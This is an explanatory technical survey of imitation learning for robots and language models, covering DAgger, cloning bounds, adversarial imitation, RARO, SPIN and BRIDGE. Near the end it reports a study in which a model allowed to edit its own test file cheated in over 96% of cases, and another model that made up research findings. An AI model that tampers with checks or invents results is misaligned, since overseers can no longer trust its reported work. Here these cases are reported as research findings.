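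### Asking the expert about the policy's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
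4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
5. Go back to step 2. At the end, keep the policy that does best in validation.

The benefit comes from measuring the policy's error rate in the states that it reaches itself. Suppose this rate is ε, and a wrong action loses at most u extra points if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the policy loses at most uTε more points than the expert. They start with the expert in control for the whole trip and hand one more step at a time to the policy. Each handover increases the loss by at most u times the chance of a wrong action at that step. With u = 1, the limit for the 100-step trip is 0.1 instead of 10. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

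In an early test with a kart-racing game, training on more expert laps didn't reduce how often the cloned policy fell off the track, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the demonstrations never showed how to get past an obstacle from right beside it.

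### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that cloning with the log loss can avoid the T² limit, which researchers had taken for over a decade as a reason to expect cloning to do badly on long tasks. They measure the share of trajectories on which the policy and the expert disagree at any step, rather than the error rate per step.

Take a policy that goes wrong somewhere on one trip in ten. The chance that 50 demonstrations all miss the problem is 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5%. This is true whether a trip takes 100 steps or 10,000, even though the error rate per step is a hundred times lower in the longer case. The number of demonstrations therefore limits the share of bad trips directly, and a bad trip can lose at most R, the range of the total reward. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, the shortfall in value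 is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R × log(2N / δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and N is the number of policies the learner chooses between. If a trip earns 1 for a delivered cup and 0 otherwise, then with 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.085 for a trip of any length. If every step can earn up to 1 point, R grows with the length, so the limit does too, but in proportion to T instead of T².

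The result requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates. The policy should also use the same network at every step, as nearly all current systems do, because a separate rule for each step would make N grow with the length. When the expert's choices are partly random, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and if every step can earn reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T².

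Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps. As episodes got longer, the clone's shortfall hardly changed on the walker and shrank slightly in the game. It grew with length in a task where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences need a more complex policy. In these tests the clone had the same network design as the expert, which guaranteed the first condition but isn't possible when the expert is a person.

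They also prove that under these conditions no method, even one that can question the expert during training, can improve on cloning for every set of candidate policies. DAgger can still help in some cases. Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors. The expert chooses the door by a very complicated rule, but a simple turn afterwards corrects the route if the robot chooses wrongly. Cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the rule. With DAgger, the robot can choose the wrong door and learn the turn from the expert.

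### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' guarantee is of little use for many robots, because any difference in action counts as a disagreement. If the expert turns the wheel by 12 degrees and the policy turns it by 12.01, every trip counts as a disagreement.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such tiny differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die out on their own, if the clone's action is a smooth, fixed function of the state. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections keep its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but wouldn't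 imitate the expert.

In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation of a system like this, an ordinary clone eventually strayed further than a policy that took random actions. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, especially when they committed to four or eight actions at a time. The researchers also prove that ordinary cloning avoids the problem if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough. The walker in the 2024 tests also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow exponentially, so such growth is a risk in some systems but shouldn't be expected in general.

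### Corrections on real robots

Recent robot studies often use corrections, usually by having a person watch the robot and take over when it goes wrong. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), which trained a robot to fold clothes, the person guides the robot back to a workable state, and the researchers add this recovery to the training data. The person steps in less often as the policy improves, so the frequency of interventions also indicates when to stop collecting data.

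The gains can be large. In *Recova* (2026), corrections raised the average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%. On one of its tasks, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. *EgoSteer* (2026) reports a rise from 22.5% to 62.5% after 8.3 hours of this training, with ten trials per task. In *CARE* (2026), adding corrective trajectories to a two-armed robot's training raised its success rate from 30.8% to 50.0%.

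These before-and-after figures mix the effect of corrections with the effect of more data. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) separates the two by comparing corrections with extra demonstrations at the same number of episodes. Corrections led to higher success across four tasks, at both 250 and 300 episodes. In a fifth task, turning a marker in the robot's hand, a person could not take over.

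Corrections help less when the expert's actions depend on something the policy can't observe. Suppose an expert checks a door once and then walks on. A robot with no memory of the check sees the same door before and after, so it may check repeatedly, and a correction that also depends on memory won't fix this. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found this pattern with experts whose behaviour depended on the past. Corrections mostly fixed basic failures such as missed insertions, but the robot still got stuck in repeated cycles.

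### Copying the brake light

Causal confusion affects cloning as well as preference models. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking perfectly from the light. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never brakes.

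Giving a cloned policy more information can make it perform worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a test in a realistic driving simulator that compared two policies, one of which also received the car's recent path. That policy predicted held-out demonstrations better, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the policy without the history, and needed 2.9 human interventions, compared with 1.3. The results varied widely between runs.

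Giving a policy past observations causes trouble because experts usually repeat their previous action. If a driver starts or stops braking 10 times in 1,000 frames, a policy that repeats the previous action is right 99% of the time. But it gets every change wrong, so a stopped car stays stopped. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Per-frame accuracy doesn't show the problem, but counting how many whole demonstrations the policy reproduces without a mistake would. Even that count would miss a policy that relies on the brake light, because the light shows the expert's action in every frame.

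De Haan and colleagues address this by training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset to use. They either ask the expert about states where policies using different subsets disagree, or run those policies and compare the rewards they earn. In their tests, the first method needed far fewer expert queries than DAgger. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses recordings of where people look to steer the policy away from irrelevant parts of the image.

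The problem is still common. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists robots whose actions depend on the camera's viewpoint instead of the instruction, and notes that each case has so far needed its own fix or laborious questioning of the expert. It also describes a shortcut in which part of a network reproduces its target exactly by copying its input. More demonstrations can't remove this shortcut, because it fits all of them perfectly.

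### Training against a discriminator

Generative adversarial imitation learning also starts from demonstrations, but it lets the robot practise. Ho and Ermon repeat three steps:

1. Run the policy and record which actions it takes in which states.
2. Train the discriminator to output D, the probability that a given state and action came from the policy and not from the expert.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log D as the reward.

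With an ideal discriminator, D is the policy's frequency divided by the sum of the policy's and the expert's frequencies. Suppose the robot takes each of the four routes on 25% of trips, while the expert always takes B. For B, D is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, which gives a reward of 1.61. For the other routes, D is 1 and the reward is 0, so the robot shifts towards B. Once the two behave alike, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 wherever they go, so the reward no longer pushes the policy to change. In theory, the process ends with the policy visiting each state-action pair as often as the expert does.

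A discriminator can detect spills that a fixed list of features leaves out, as long as the state records them. If B closes for repairs, a robot that matches minutes and spills takes D, whose features are identical to B's. But the ideal discriminator gave A, C and D the same reward of zero, so a robot trained on that reward has no reason to choose D over the wet route or the slow one. In practice, a neural network may give D more reward because D resembles B in some way, but the expert may not care about that resemblance.

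The reward also changes whenever the policy does, which can make training unstable. Suppose the expert splits trips evenly between B and D, and the robot currently takes only B. A perfect discriminator then gives a reward of 0.41 for B and an unlimited reward for D. If the robot switches entirely to D, the two rewards swap, and it may go back and forth without settling on an even split. Ho and Ermon therefore limit how far the policy can change in one update. Training can instead stall if the robot takes only A and C, because a perfect discriminator gives both a reward of zero and the policy has no direction in which to improve.

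In Ho and Ermon's 2016 tests, the adversarial method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on simulated bodies. On a humanoid, it matched the expert, while cloning stayed below 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on a simple reaching task. The adversarial method took about as much practice as training the original expert by reinforcement learning, which is a serious drawback on a real machine and may be why the 2026 robot studies above built on cloning and corrections instead.

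### What copying leaves out

Direct imitation, or behaviour cloning, trains the policy to reproduce what an expert actually did. The feeding robot moved the spoon behind the person's head because its learned reward favoured that position. Cloning doesn't maximise a reward, so a cloned robot may still end up there through a series of mistakes, but its training doesn't encourage it to.

However, the log loss does not show which deviations from the demonstrations are worse. Suppose the expert always takes B. A robot that takes B on 90% of trips and D on the rest has a loss of 0.11 per trip, and so does a robot that takes B on 90% and A on the rest. But the first robot earns −3 on average, the same as the expert, while the second earns −3.2. Comparisons of A with D would show which deviation is worse.

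Imitation also can't correct the expert's mistakes. A policy cloned from someone who always takes A will spill the coffee every time. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, note that imitators aren't in general meant to outperform their expert, and that flawed experts can pass on their errors. Imitators copy the expert's pace too. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI system helps robots perform learned tasks up to 3.2 times faster*, describes a Georgia Tech system that can exceed that pace, but the engineers supplied the preference for speed, not the demonstrations.

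Other systems improve on their demonstrations by adding information about success. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, had robots propose corrections to their own failures and rank those corrections by predicted progress. The success rate across seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81% without human intervention.

*浙大推出 GR‑BC 算法，挖掘失败试错数据提升机器人精细操作能力* (杨, 2026) describes a method called GR-BC. It sorts good moves from bad ones within each attempt, since a successful attempt at fitting a memory module may include a slip and a failed one may include a good alignment. The method links similar states across attempts, works backwards from successful endings to estimate how far each state is from success, and clones only the pieces that make enough progress. On four fine assembly tasks, it succeeded about 91% of the time, compared with 64%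 for a DAgger-style method that gave all the data equal weight.

The coffee robot could similarly use a sensor under the cup to leave every trip with a spill out of the data. That would remove A, but B and C both arrive without a spill, so someone would still have to tell the robot that three minutes is better than six.

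## Learning from expert answers in language models

For language models, behavioural cloning is called supervised fine-tuning, and the data are questions paired with experts' answers. When a model reasons, it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Experts usually publish only the finished poem or solution, so the data contain no such steps to copy.

In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, the player has to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. For 19, 11, 48 and 6, the expert's answer might be 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). A model fine-tuned on such answers learns to write an expression straight after the question. It gets no practice at trying a combination, finding that the result is too high and trying another.

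### Adding up all the reasoning

One way to train the missing steps is to raise the total probability of reaching the expert's answer by any reasoning at all:

P(answer) = sum over every possible reasoning z of P(z) × P(answer after z)

Suppose the model could write only three pieces of reasoning, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and would then give the expert's answer with probabilities 0, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. Its overall probability of giving the expert's answer is 0.03 + 0.09 = 0.12. Three quarters of that comes from the third piece, so training to raise the overall probability would make that piece more common, even though no expert wrote it.

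A real model has far more than three options. If it can choose from 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it could write 10^10,240 different pieces of reasoning 2,048 tokens long. No computer can add up that many terms. Researchers can sample a few pieces, but most of what a weak model writes doesn't bring it closer to the expert's answer.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) tried a sampling method that rewards reasoning according to how probable it makes the expert's answer. The model solved 2.2% of Countdown puzzles after training with this method, compared with 2.0% before. When they instead had the model write a justification for each expert answer and fine-tuned it on both, it solved 12.5%. With ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone, it solved 40.7%.

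### A reward from two sets of answers

Their own method, RARO, uses inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward whose best policy gives the expert's answers a high probability. With the usual penalty λ for leaving the reference policy, that best policy has the form already derived for direct preference optimisation. To raise the average log-probability that it gives to the expert's answers, one adjusts the reward r in the direction

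(1/λ) × (average slope of r on expert answers − average slope of r on policy answers)

The second average comes from Z, the number that makes the probabilities in that derivation add up to 1. Z grows whenever the reward rises for an answer the policy often gives.

Suppose the expert answers a maths question with π, while the policy answers π on 30% of tries and 8π/3 on the rest. If the reward is a separate number for each answer and λ is 1, the slope for π is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the slope for 8π/3 is −0.7. The update therefore raises the reward for π and lowers it for the other answer. Once the policy always answers π, the two averages cancel and the reward stops changing.

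The reasoning doesn't appear in this formula, because the reward depends only on the question and the answer. Reinforcement learning trains the reasoning indirectly. When an answer gets a high reward, the update raises the probability of everything the model wrote before it.

### The critic, the tie and the replay buffer

In RARO, the reward comes from a *critic*, a language model used to distinguish expert answers from policy answers. Cai and colleagues first considered a critic that evaluates one answer at a time, like the discriminator in generative adversarial imitation learning. As the policy improves, its answers become harder for this critic to distinguish from expert answers. If the policy were perfect, the critic would do no better than chance, and the policy would get random rewards.

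They therefore show the critic both answers to the same question. It writes out its own reasoning, then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. For Countdown and maths, the rewards are:

| Critic's verdict | Reward for the policy | Reward for the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.6 | 0.55 |

Calling a tie is better for the critic whenever its chance of being right is below 55%, as when it can't distinguish the answers and would average 0.5 by guessing. The policy then gets 0.6 every time instead of 0 or 1 with equal probability.

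Here is one round with invented verdicts. The policy makes four attempts at the puzzle above (the real system makes 16).

| Policy's answer | Value | Critic's verdict | Policy's reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 / (19 − 11 − 6) | 24 | Tie | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 48 / (19 − 11) × 6 | 36 | Expert's is the expert's | 0 | −0.4 |
| 19 + 11 − 48 / 6 | 22 | Policy's is the expert's | 1 | +0.6 |
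| 48 / 6 + 19 − 11 | 16 | Expert's is the expert's | 0 | −0.4 |

Training makes the first and third attempts, and the reasoning that led to them, more likely, and the other two less likely. The third attempt is wrong, so reinforcing it makes the policy worse. But the critic received no reward for its third verdict, so the same round also trains the critic to avoid that mistake.

The third pair then goes into a *replay buffer* of all past pairs, which supplies half of the critic's training pairs. Without the buffer, the policy can return to an old trick once the critic no longer detects it. A single language model serves as both policy and critic, which saves memory and lets one update train both.

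### How well RARO worked

Cai and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. For Countdown, they used GPT-5's solutions as the expert answers. For DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 maths problems, they used only the final answers. For poetry, they used roughly 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem was better than the original. The last row below shows reinforcement learning with a *verifier*, a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

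| Method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems judged better than the expert's, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Reward for making the expert's answer probable | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

On Countdown, RARO performed nearly as well as training with a verifier. On DeepMath, it achieved about 60% of the improvement that training with a verifier did, while fine-tuning on the answers slightly lowered accuracy.

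The Countdown results also suggest that RARO trained the reasoning itself. When Cai and colleagues raised the output limit from 256 tokens to 4,096, RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 61.3%. The fine-tuned model was more accurate at 256 tokens, but it stayed at 40.7% because it did not use the extra tokens.

The critic remained useful after training. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

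To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on DeepMath with the smallest model:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the evidence that sharing one model or allowing ties helps is weak. The last two changes removed the whole advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which reached 35.7%. A critic that didn't reason called every pair a tie, so the policy had nothing to learn from. Without the replay buffer, training oscillated after about 300 steps, and the critic also ended up defaulting to ties.

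These results come from small models with short reasoning, and it isn't clear that they carry over to larger ones. On Countdown, the model with 3 billion parameters scored 49.7%, lower than the one with 1.5 billion, although training with a verifier showed a similar drop. RARO also needs more training steps than a verifier does, and each step takes 15% to 32% longer.

RARO's training used some knowledge of correctness beyond the expert's answers. For maths, Cai and colleagues prompted the critic to decide which answer is correct rather than which one an expert wrote. They also dropped every Countdown puzzle that GPT-5 failed to solve. For each method, they kept the version with the best validation score, and computing that score on the two mathematical tasks requires a verifier.

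The poetry result depends on how GPT-5 judges poems, and human readers may judge them differently. The comparison also favours the expert in one way, because GPT-5 wrote each prompt to describe the expert's poem.

### Always preferring the expert's answer

A simpler way to use the same data is to turn it into ordinary comparisons. For each question, the model writes an answer, and the label says that the expert's answer is better. Nobody has to judge anything. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind called SPIN:

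1. Start from a model already fine-tuned on the expert's answers.
2. Have it write its own answer to each question.
3. Train a new version to prefer the expert's answers to these, using the loss from direct preference optimisation with the old version as the reference.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new version.

If training in step 3 were perfect, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to

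old probability × (expert's probability / old probability)^(1/λ)

Training makes an answer more common if the expert gives it more often than the model does, and less common if the expert gives it less often. The model stops changing once its distribution equals the expert's. Chen and colleagues prove that training can settle only at this point, provided that the model can represent the expert's distribution and λ is suitable.

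A larger λ makes the model change less in each round. Suppose the expert opens 80% of replies with a greeting and the model opens 50% with one. With λ = 1, the model reaches 80% in a single round. With λ = 2, it reaches 67%, then 74%, and keeps getting closer to 80%. With λ = 0.5, it overshoots to 94%, then alternates between 50% and 94% forever. Chen and colleagues note that a larger λ makes training more stable as the model nears the expert.

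Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 questions from its original fine-tuning data. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while two more passes of fine-tuning on the original data added less than 1 point. After two rounds, the SPIN model outperformed a model trained on 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. The gains shrank from round to round, as expected when a method's target is fixed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the expert's data limits how well the model can perform.

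Cai and colleagues included a similar method among those they compared with RARO. It ran three rounds of direct preference optimisation, starting from the fine-tuned model. The poetry columns give GPT-5's scores out of 100.

| Stage | Countdown, 1.5 billion | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 1.5 billion | Poetry, 3 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 53.7 | 57.4 | 65.4 |
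| Round 1 | 40.4% | 36.9% | 48.6 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| Round 2 | 32.5% | 36.5% | 10.3 | 57.1 | 66.5 |
| Round 3 | 32.2% | 32.8% | 29.3 | 69.8 | 54.1 |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 67.8 | 71.9 | 77.3 |

On the two mathematical tasks, the model scored below its starting point after every round. Results on poetry were inconsistent: the 3-billion-parameter model ended 12 points above supervised fine-tuning, while the smallest model's performance collapsed in the second round.

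A likely reason for the losses in mathematics is that the labels allow no ties. If the expert writes 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, the label still counts the model's answer as worse, and training lowers the probability of a correct answer. As the model improves, more of its pairs contain two correct answers. A bad line in a poem, however, is probably almost always worse than the published poem.

### What a label of origin teaches

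Labels of this kind record who wrote each answer and nothing about its quality. With unlimited pairs, the Bradley-Terry reward that fits them best is, up to a constant,

log(how often the expert gives the answer / how often the model gives it)

Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and the model 60%. The expert also draws a box around 90% of final answers, and the model around 10%. If boxing has nothing to do with being right, the best-fitting rewards are those in the second column:

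| Answer | Reward at first | Reward once the model boxes 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right, boxed | 2.60 | 0.41 |
| Wrong, boxed | 0.81 | −1.39 |
| Right, not boxed | −1.79 | 0.41 |
| Wrong, not boxed | −3.58 | −1.39 |

At first, a wrong answer in a box receives a much higher reward than a right answer without one, because boxing is the easiest way to tell the two sources apart. A policy trained on this reward would learn to box its answers. If researchers then collect new pairs, the boxes no longer distinguish the sources, and only correctness still affects the reward. So a fixed set of such pairs may teach mostly style, while repeated rounds can in principle teach correctness too, but only if the critic can recognise a correct answer without the easy cues.

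The evidence on whether this happens in practice is mixed. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a critic on complete solutions, including the expert's written reasoning. A small model reached 31% on school maths problems when the labels showed only whether the expert or the model had written a solution. It reached 56% when they labelled the model's own solutions as expert solutions whenever the final answers agreed. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

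*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 22,000 human corrections to faulty programs. A model rewarded only for making its corrections look human learned to make small edits, as people do, but fixed no more programs than before. In another test, a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training.

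The most favourable results come from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026). Its judge is given one final answer at a time and estimates the probability that it came from the expert. This probability is the policy's only reward. The judge is a separate model, so it can be much larger than the policy.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Judge as large as the policy | Larger judge | Verifier |
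|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 86.1% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Countdown, answered in code | 44.9% | 71.8% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Chemical formula of a molecule | 94.5% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

With the larger judges, this method did at least as well as the verifier, although Bou and colleagues trained it for longer. Fine-tuning on answers leaves out the working, which matters most clearly in multiplication because few models can write down an eight-digit product without working it out first. On the chemistry task, fine-tuning did best, which suggests that the task needs little written reasoning.

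The size of the judge seems to explain part of the disagreement between these studies, but the form of the answers probably explains more. Style can hardly vary when the answer is a product or a formula, so a judge has little except correctness on which to base its decision. A worked solution or a computer program offers many other cues.

### Rewards for the expert's reasoning

Some experts do write down their steps. Fanconi and colleagues wanted a reward for those steps, which they learned from human solutions to school maths problems and from machine-written reasoning about medicine and general science. Their critic trains on two groups of solutions:

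- The good group contains the expert's solutions and any of the model's own solutions that end in the expert's answer.
- The bad group contains the model's other solutions and altered copies of the expert's, with a sign flipped or a number changed.

Both groups now contain writing by the model and the expert, so authorship is a much poorer guide to which group an answer belongs to. The altered copies raised the correlation between reward and correctness further, to 0.54, and lowered the correlation between reward and correct formatting from 0.28 to 0.11.

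The researchers compared versions of the critic that scored every token, every fifteenth token, or only the last one. Scoring only the last token beat fine-tuning on the same solutions in seven of nine combinations of model and subject, though some of the gaps were small. It raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in school maths from 70.1% to 85.8%, compared with 89.0% for a verifier. Scoring every token gave that model only 38.4%. Frequent scores contain more of the critic's mistakes, and in some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy didn't.

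More frequent scoring helped find errors. The researchers inserted one mistake into each correct solution and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. With the best critic, which scored every fifteenth token, this fall came within seven tokens of the mistake 86.1% of the time, compared with 56% by chance.

Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no verifier, but in a multiple-choice exam or a maths problem with one right answer, checking whether an answer matches a correct expert answer also checks whether it is correct. The method would be harder to use for poems, because two good poems almost never match.

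### Same answer, same reasoning, right result

A policy can match the expert's answers without reasoning as the expert does. RARO doesn't show its critic the policy's reasoning, so in the terms used for the coffee robot, the answer is the only feature the policy has to match. Cai and colleagues print an example in which the policy solves the puzzle above on its twentieth try, after calling 36 "too low" for a target of 24 and getting 48 / 13 wrong. Such errors hardly matter for a puzzle, but a doctor may need to check the steps behind a medical diagnosis, and a reward that depends only on the answer does not ensure that those steps are sound.

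Like a cloned policy, a policy trained with RARO can learn the expert's consistent errors, because the critic is rewarded for picking the expert's answer even when that answer is wrong. This problem couldn't appear in the Countdown data, where all the expert answers were correct.

Bou and colleagues trained a model that matched expert writing well without needing to be correct. It wrote abstracts for US medical research grants from the title alone. Scientists who saw a real abstract next to a generated one mistook the real one for the generated one in 55% of pairs, about the rate expected from guessing. For three leading commercial models, the figure was between 21% and 37%. The convincing abstracts included preliminary findings, which the model must have made up because it had no research results to draw on.

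Imitation can damage a related skill. According to *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), training a model only to imitate counterexamples to false mathematical claims ruined its ability to recognise true theorems, and reinforcement learning with a verifier repaired it.

When a verifier exists, researchers can reward an answer for being both correct and human-looking. Damani and colleagues multiply the two rewards, so an answer that fails the verifier's check gets no reward. In the program-repair task, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as people's. Training on the check alone made the model rewrite whole programs.

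The demonstrations also helped where the check had a flaw. In a version of Countdown that let the model edit the file used to test its answer, a model trained on the check cheated in more than 96% of cases, even with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. With the combined reward, it cheated in 1%, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common in the model's answers, the discriminator could treat it as a sign that the model had written them.

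## Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Developers of chat assistants usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations written by people, then train it on comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The demonstrations therefore set the starting point and limit how far the comparisons can move the policy. Until recently, nobody had proved how much this order reduces the data needed, or when it works better than using one kind of data alone.

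### BRIDGE, step by step

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supply a proof for an algorithm called BRIDGE. It works as follows:

1. Clone the expert from n demonstrations. Use the same recordings to estimate how actions change the state.
2. Draw a confidence set around the clone. This is the set of all policies whose trajectories are distributed much like the clone's, with a radius wide enough to include the expert with high probability.
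3. Fit reward weights to the comparisons collected so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. Drop every policy in the set that is clearly worse than another one, after allowing for uncertainty about the weights and the environment.
5. Among the remaining policies, find the two whose comparison would teach the most. Their average features should differ in a direction where the weights are still uncertain, and their trips should pass through states with little data.
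6. Generate a trajectory from each, ask the expert which is better, and go back to step 3. At the end, return the policy with the highest estimated score.

The radius in step 2 is a Hellinger distance, which is at most 1. If each of two policies always responds to a given state with the same action, the squared distance between them is the probability that a trip reaches a state where they would act differently. For example, a policy that agrees with the clone from start to finish on 96% of trips has a squared distance of 0.04 from it, and so a distance of 0.2.

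In the cup problem, a clone of the expert takes route B. Route D's first turn always differs from B's, so its distance from the clone is 1, the same as for the wet route A and the slow route C. A tight confidence set therefore excludes all three. This does no harm here because no route is better than B, but it shows that the set selects routes for their resemblance to the expert, not for their quality.

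### The regret bound and its assumptions

In each round the learner tries two policies, and the regret for that round is the average of their two shortfalls from the best policy. Macuglia and colleagues prove that with high probability the total over T rounds is at most a constant times

√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n × γ)

where γ is the smallest probability with which the expert reaches any state and action that they ever reach at a given step. The constant hides logarithms and factors that grow with the number of states and the length of the task, so only relative sizes mean anything. With 100 rounds and γ = 0.01, the expression is 47 for 10 demonstrations, 18 for 100 and 2 for 10,000.

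The proof needs several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The expert is optimal, and the learner's set of candidate policies includes the expert's.
- The learner knows a feature map under which the true reward is a weighted sum, and both the features and the weights have known limits.
- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- γ is greater than zero.

The last assumption can loosen the bound. If the expert passes through a corridor on only one trip in 1,000, γ is at most 0.001, and the second term is about three times as large as with γ = 0.01. The appendix also contains a term, omitted from the headline bound, that shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so halving it takes 16 times as many demonstrations.

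### How many demonstrations before the bound helps

The demonstrations reduce regret because they limit how different two candidate policies can be. If no trajectory's feature vector is longer than B, the average features of any two policies can differ by at most 2B. For policies inside the confidence set, Macuglia and colleagues state a tighter limit:

difference in average features ≤ 4√2 × B / √n

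With B = 1, this improves on the trivial limit of 2 only when n is greater than 8. At 100 demonstrations it is 0.57, so if the weight vector has length 1, no two candidates differ in value by more than that.

This limit follows from their proof only if the radius of the set is 1/√n. The radius in their own theorem is much larger, because it includes factors for the number of states and actions, the length of the task and the chance of error. The effect shows up even in the smallest problem they test, called StarMDP, which has 5 states, 4 actions and 8 steps. Allowing a 5% chance of error gives:

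| Version of the limit | Value at 100 demonstrations | Demonstrations needed to get below 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As stated, with radius 1/√n | 0.57 | 9 |
| With the proof's constants, environment known | 6.5 | 1,052 |
| With the radius theorem's constants, environment estimated | 145 | About 970,000 |

The last row leaves out the part of the radius that depends on γ, and including it would only increase the radius. At 100 demonstrations the guaranteed set contains every policy, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer BRIDGE to comparisons alone.

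These constants matter only once there are so many demonstrations that the clone needs little help. The expert is assumed to be optimal, so a perfect copy would have no regret, and cloning with enough data would suffice. StarMDP has 1,024 policies that always act the same way in the same state. For that number of policies, the bound by Foster and colleagues limits the clone's shortfall to about 8% of the range of total reward at 1,052 demonstrations, and to less than 0.01% at 970,000. The regret bound is therefore best read as showing the direction of the effect. Experiments are needed to find out whether comparisons help when demonstrations are scarce.

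### Four environments

Macuglia and colleagues ran BRIDGE on StarMDP with 2 demonstrations, a 4-by-4 grid with 10, the Reacher arm with 20, and a simulated four-legged Ant with 30. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward. In all four environments, BRIDGE built up less regret than both the clone and a method that used comparisons without the confidence set.

In Ant, a cloned policy soon walks nearly as well as the expert but still falls over occasionally. Eliminating the remaining falls by cloning takes many more demonstrations, but comparisons can pick out a policy that falls less often.

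The implementation of BRIDGE differs a lot from the theory. For Reacher and Ant, the researchers made the candidate policies by adding small or large amounts of random noise to the clone, so BRIDGE chose from a list of altered clones instead of training a new policy. They measured closeness by average features and set the radius by hand. The rival method searched the same list, so it benefited from the demonstrations too. The results support the narrower claim that searching near the clone is faster than searching further away.

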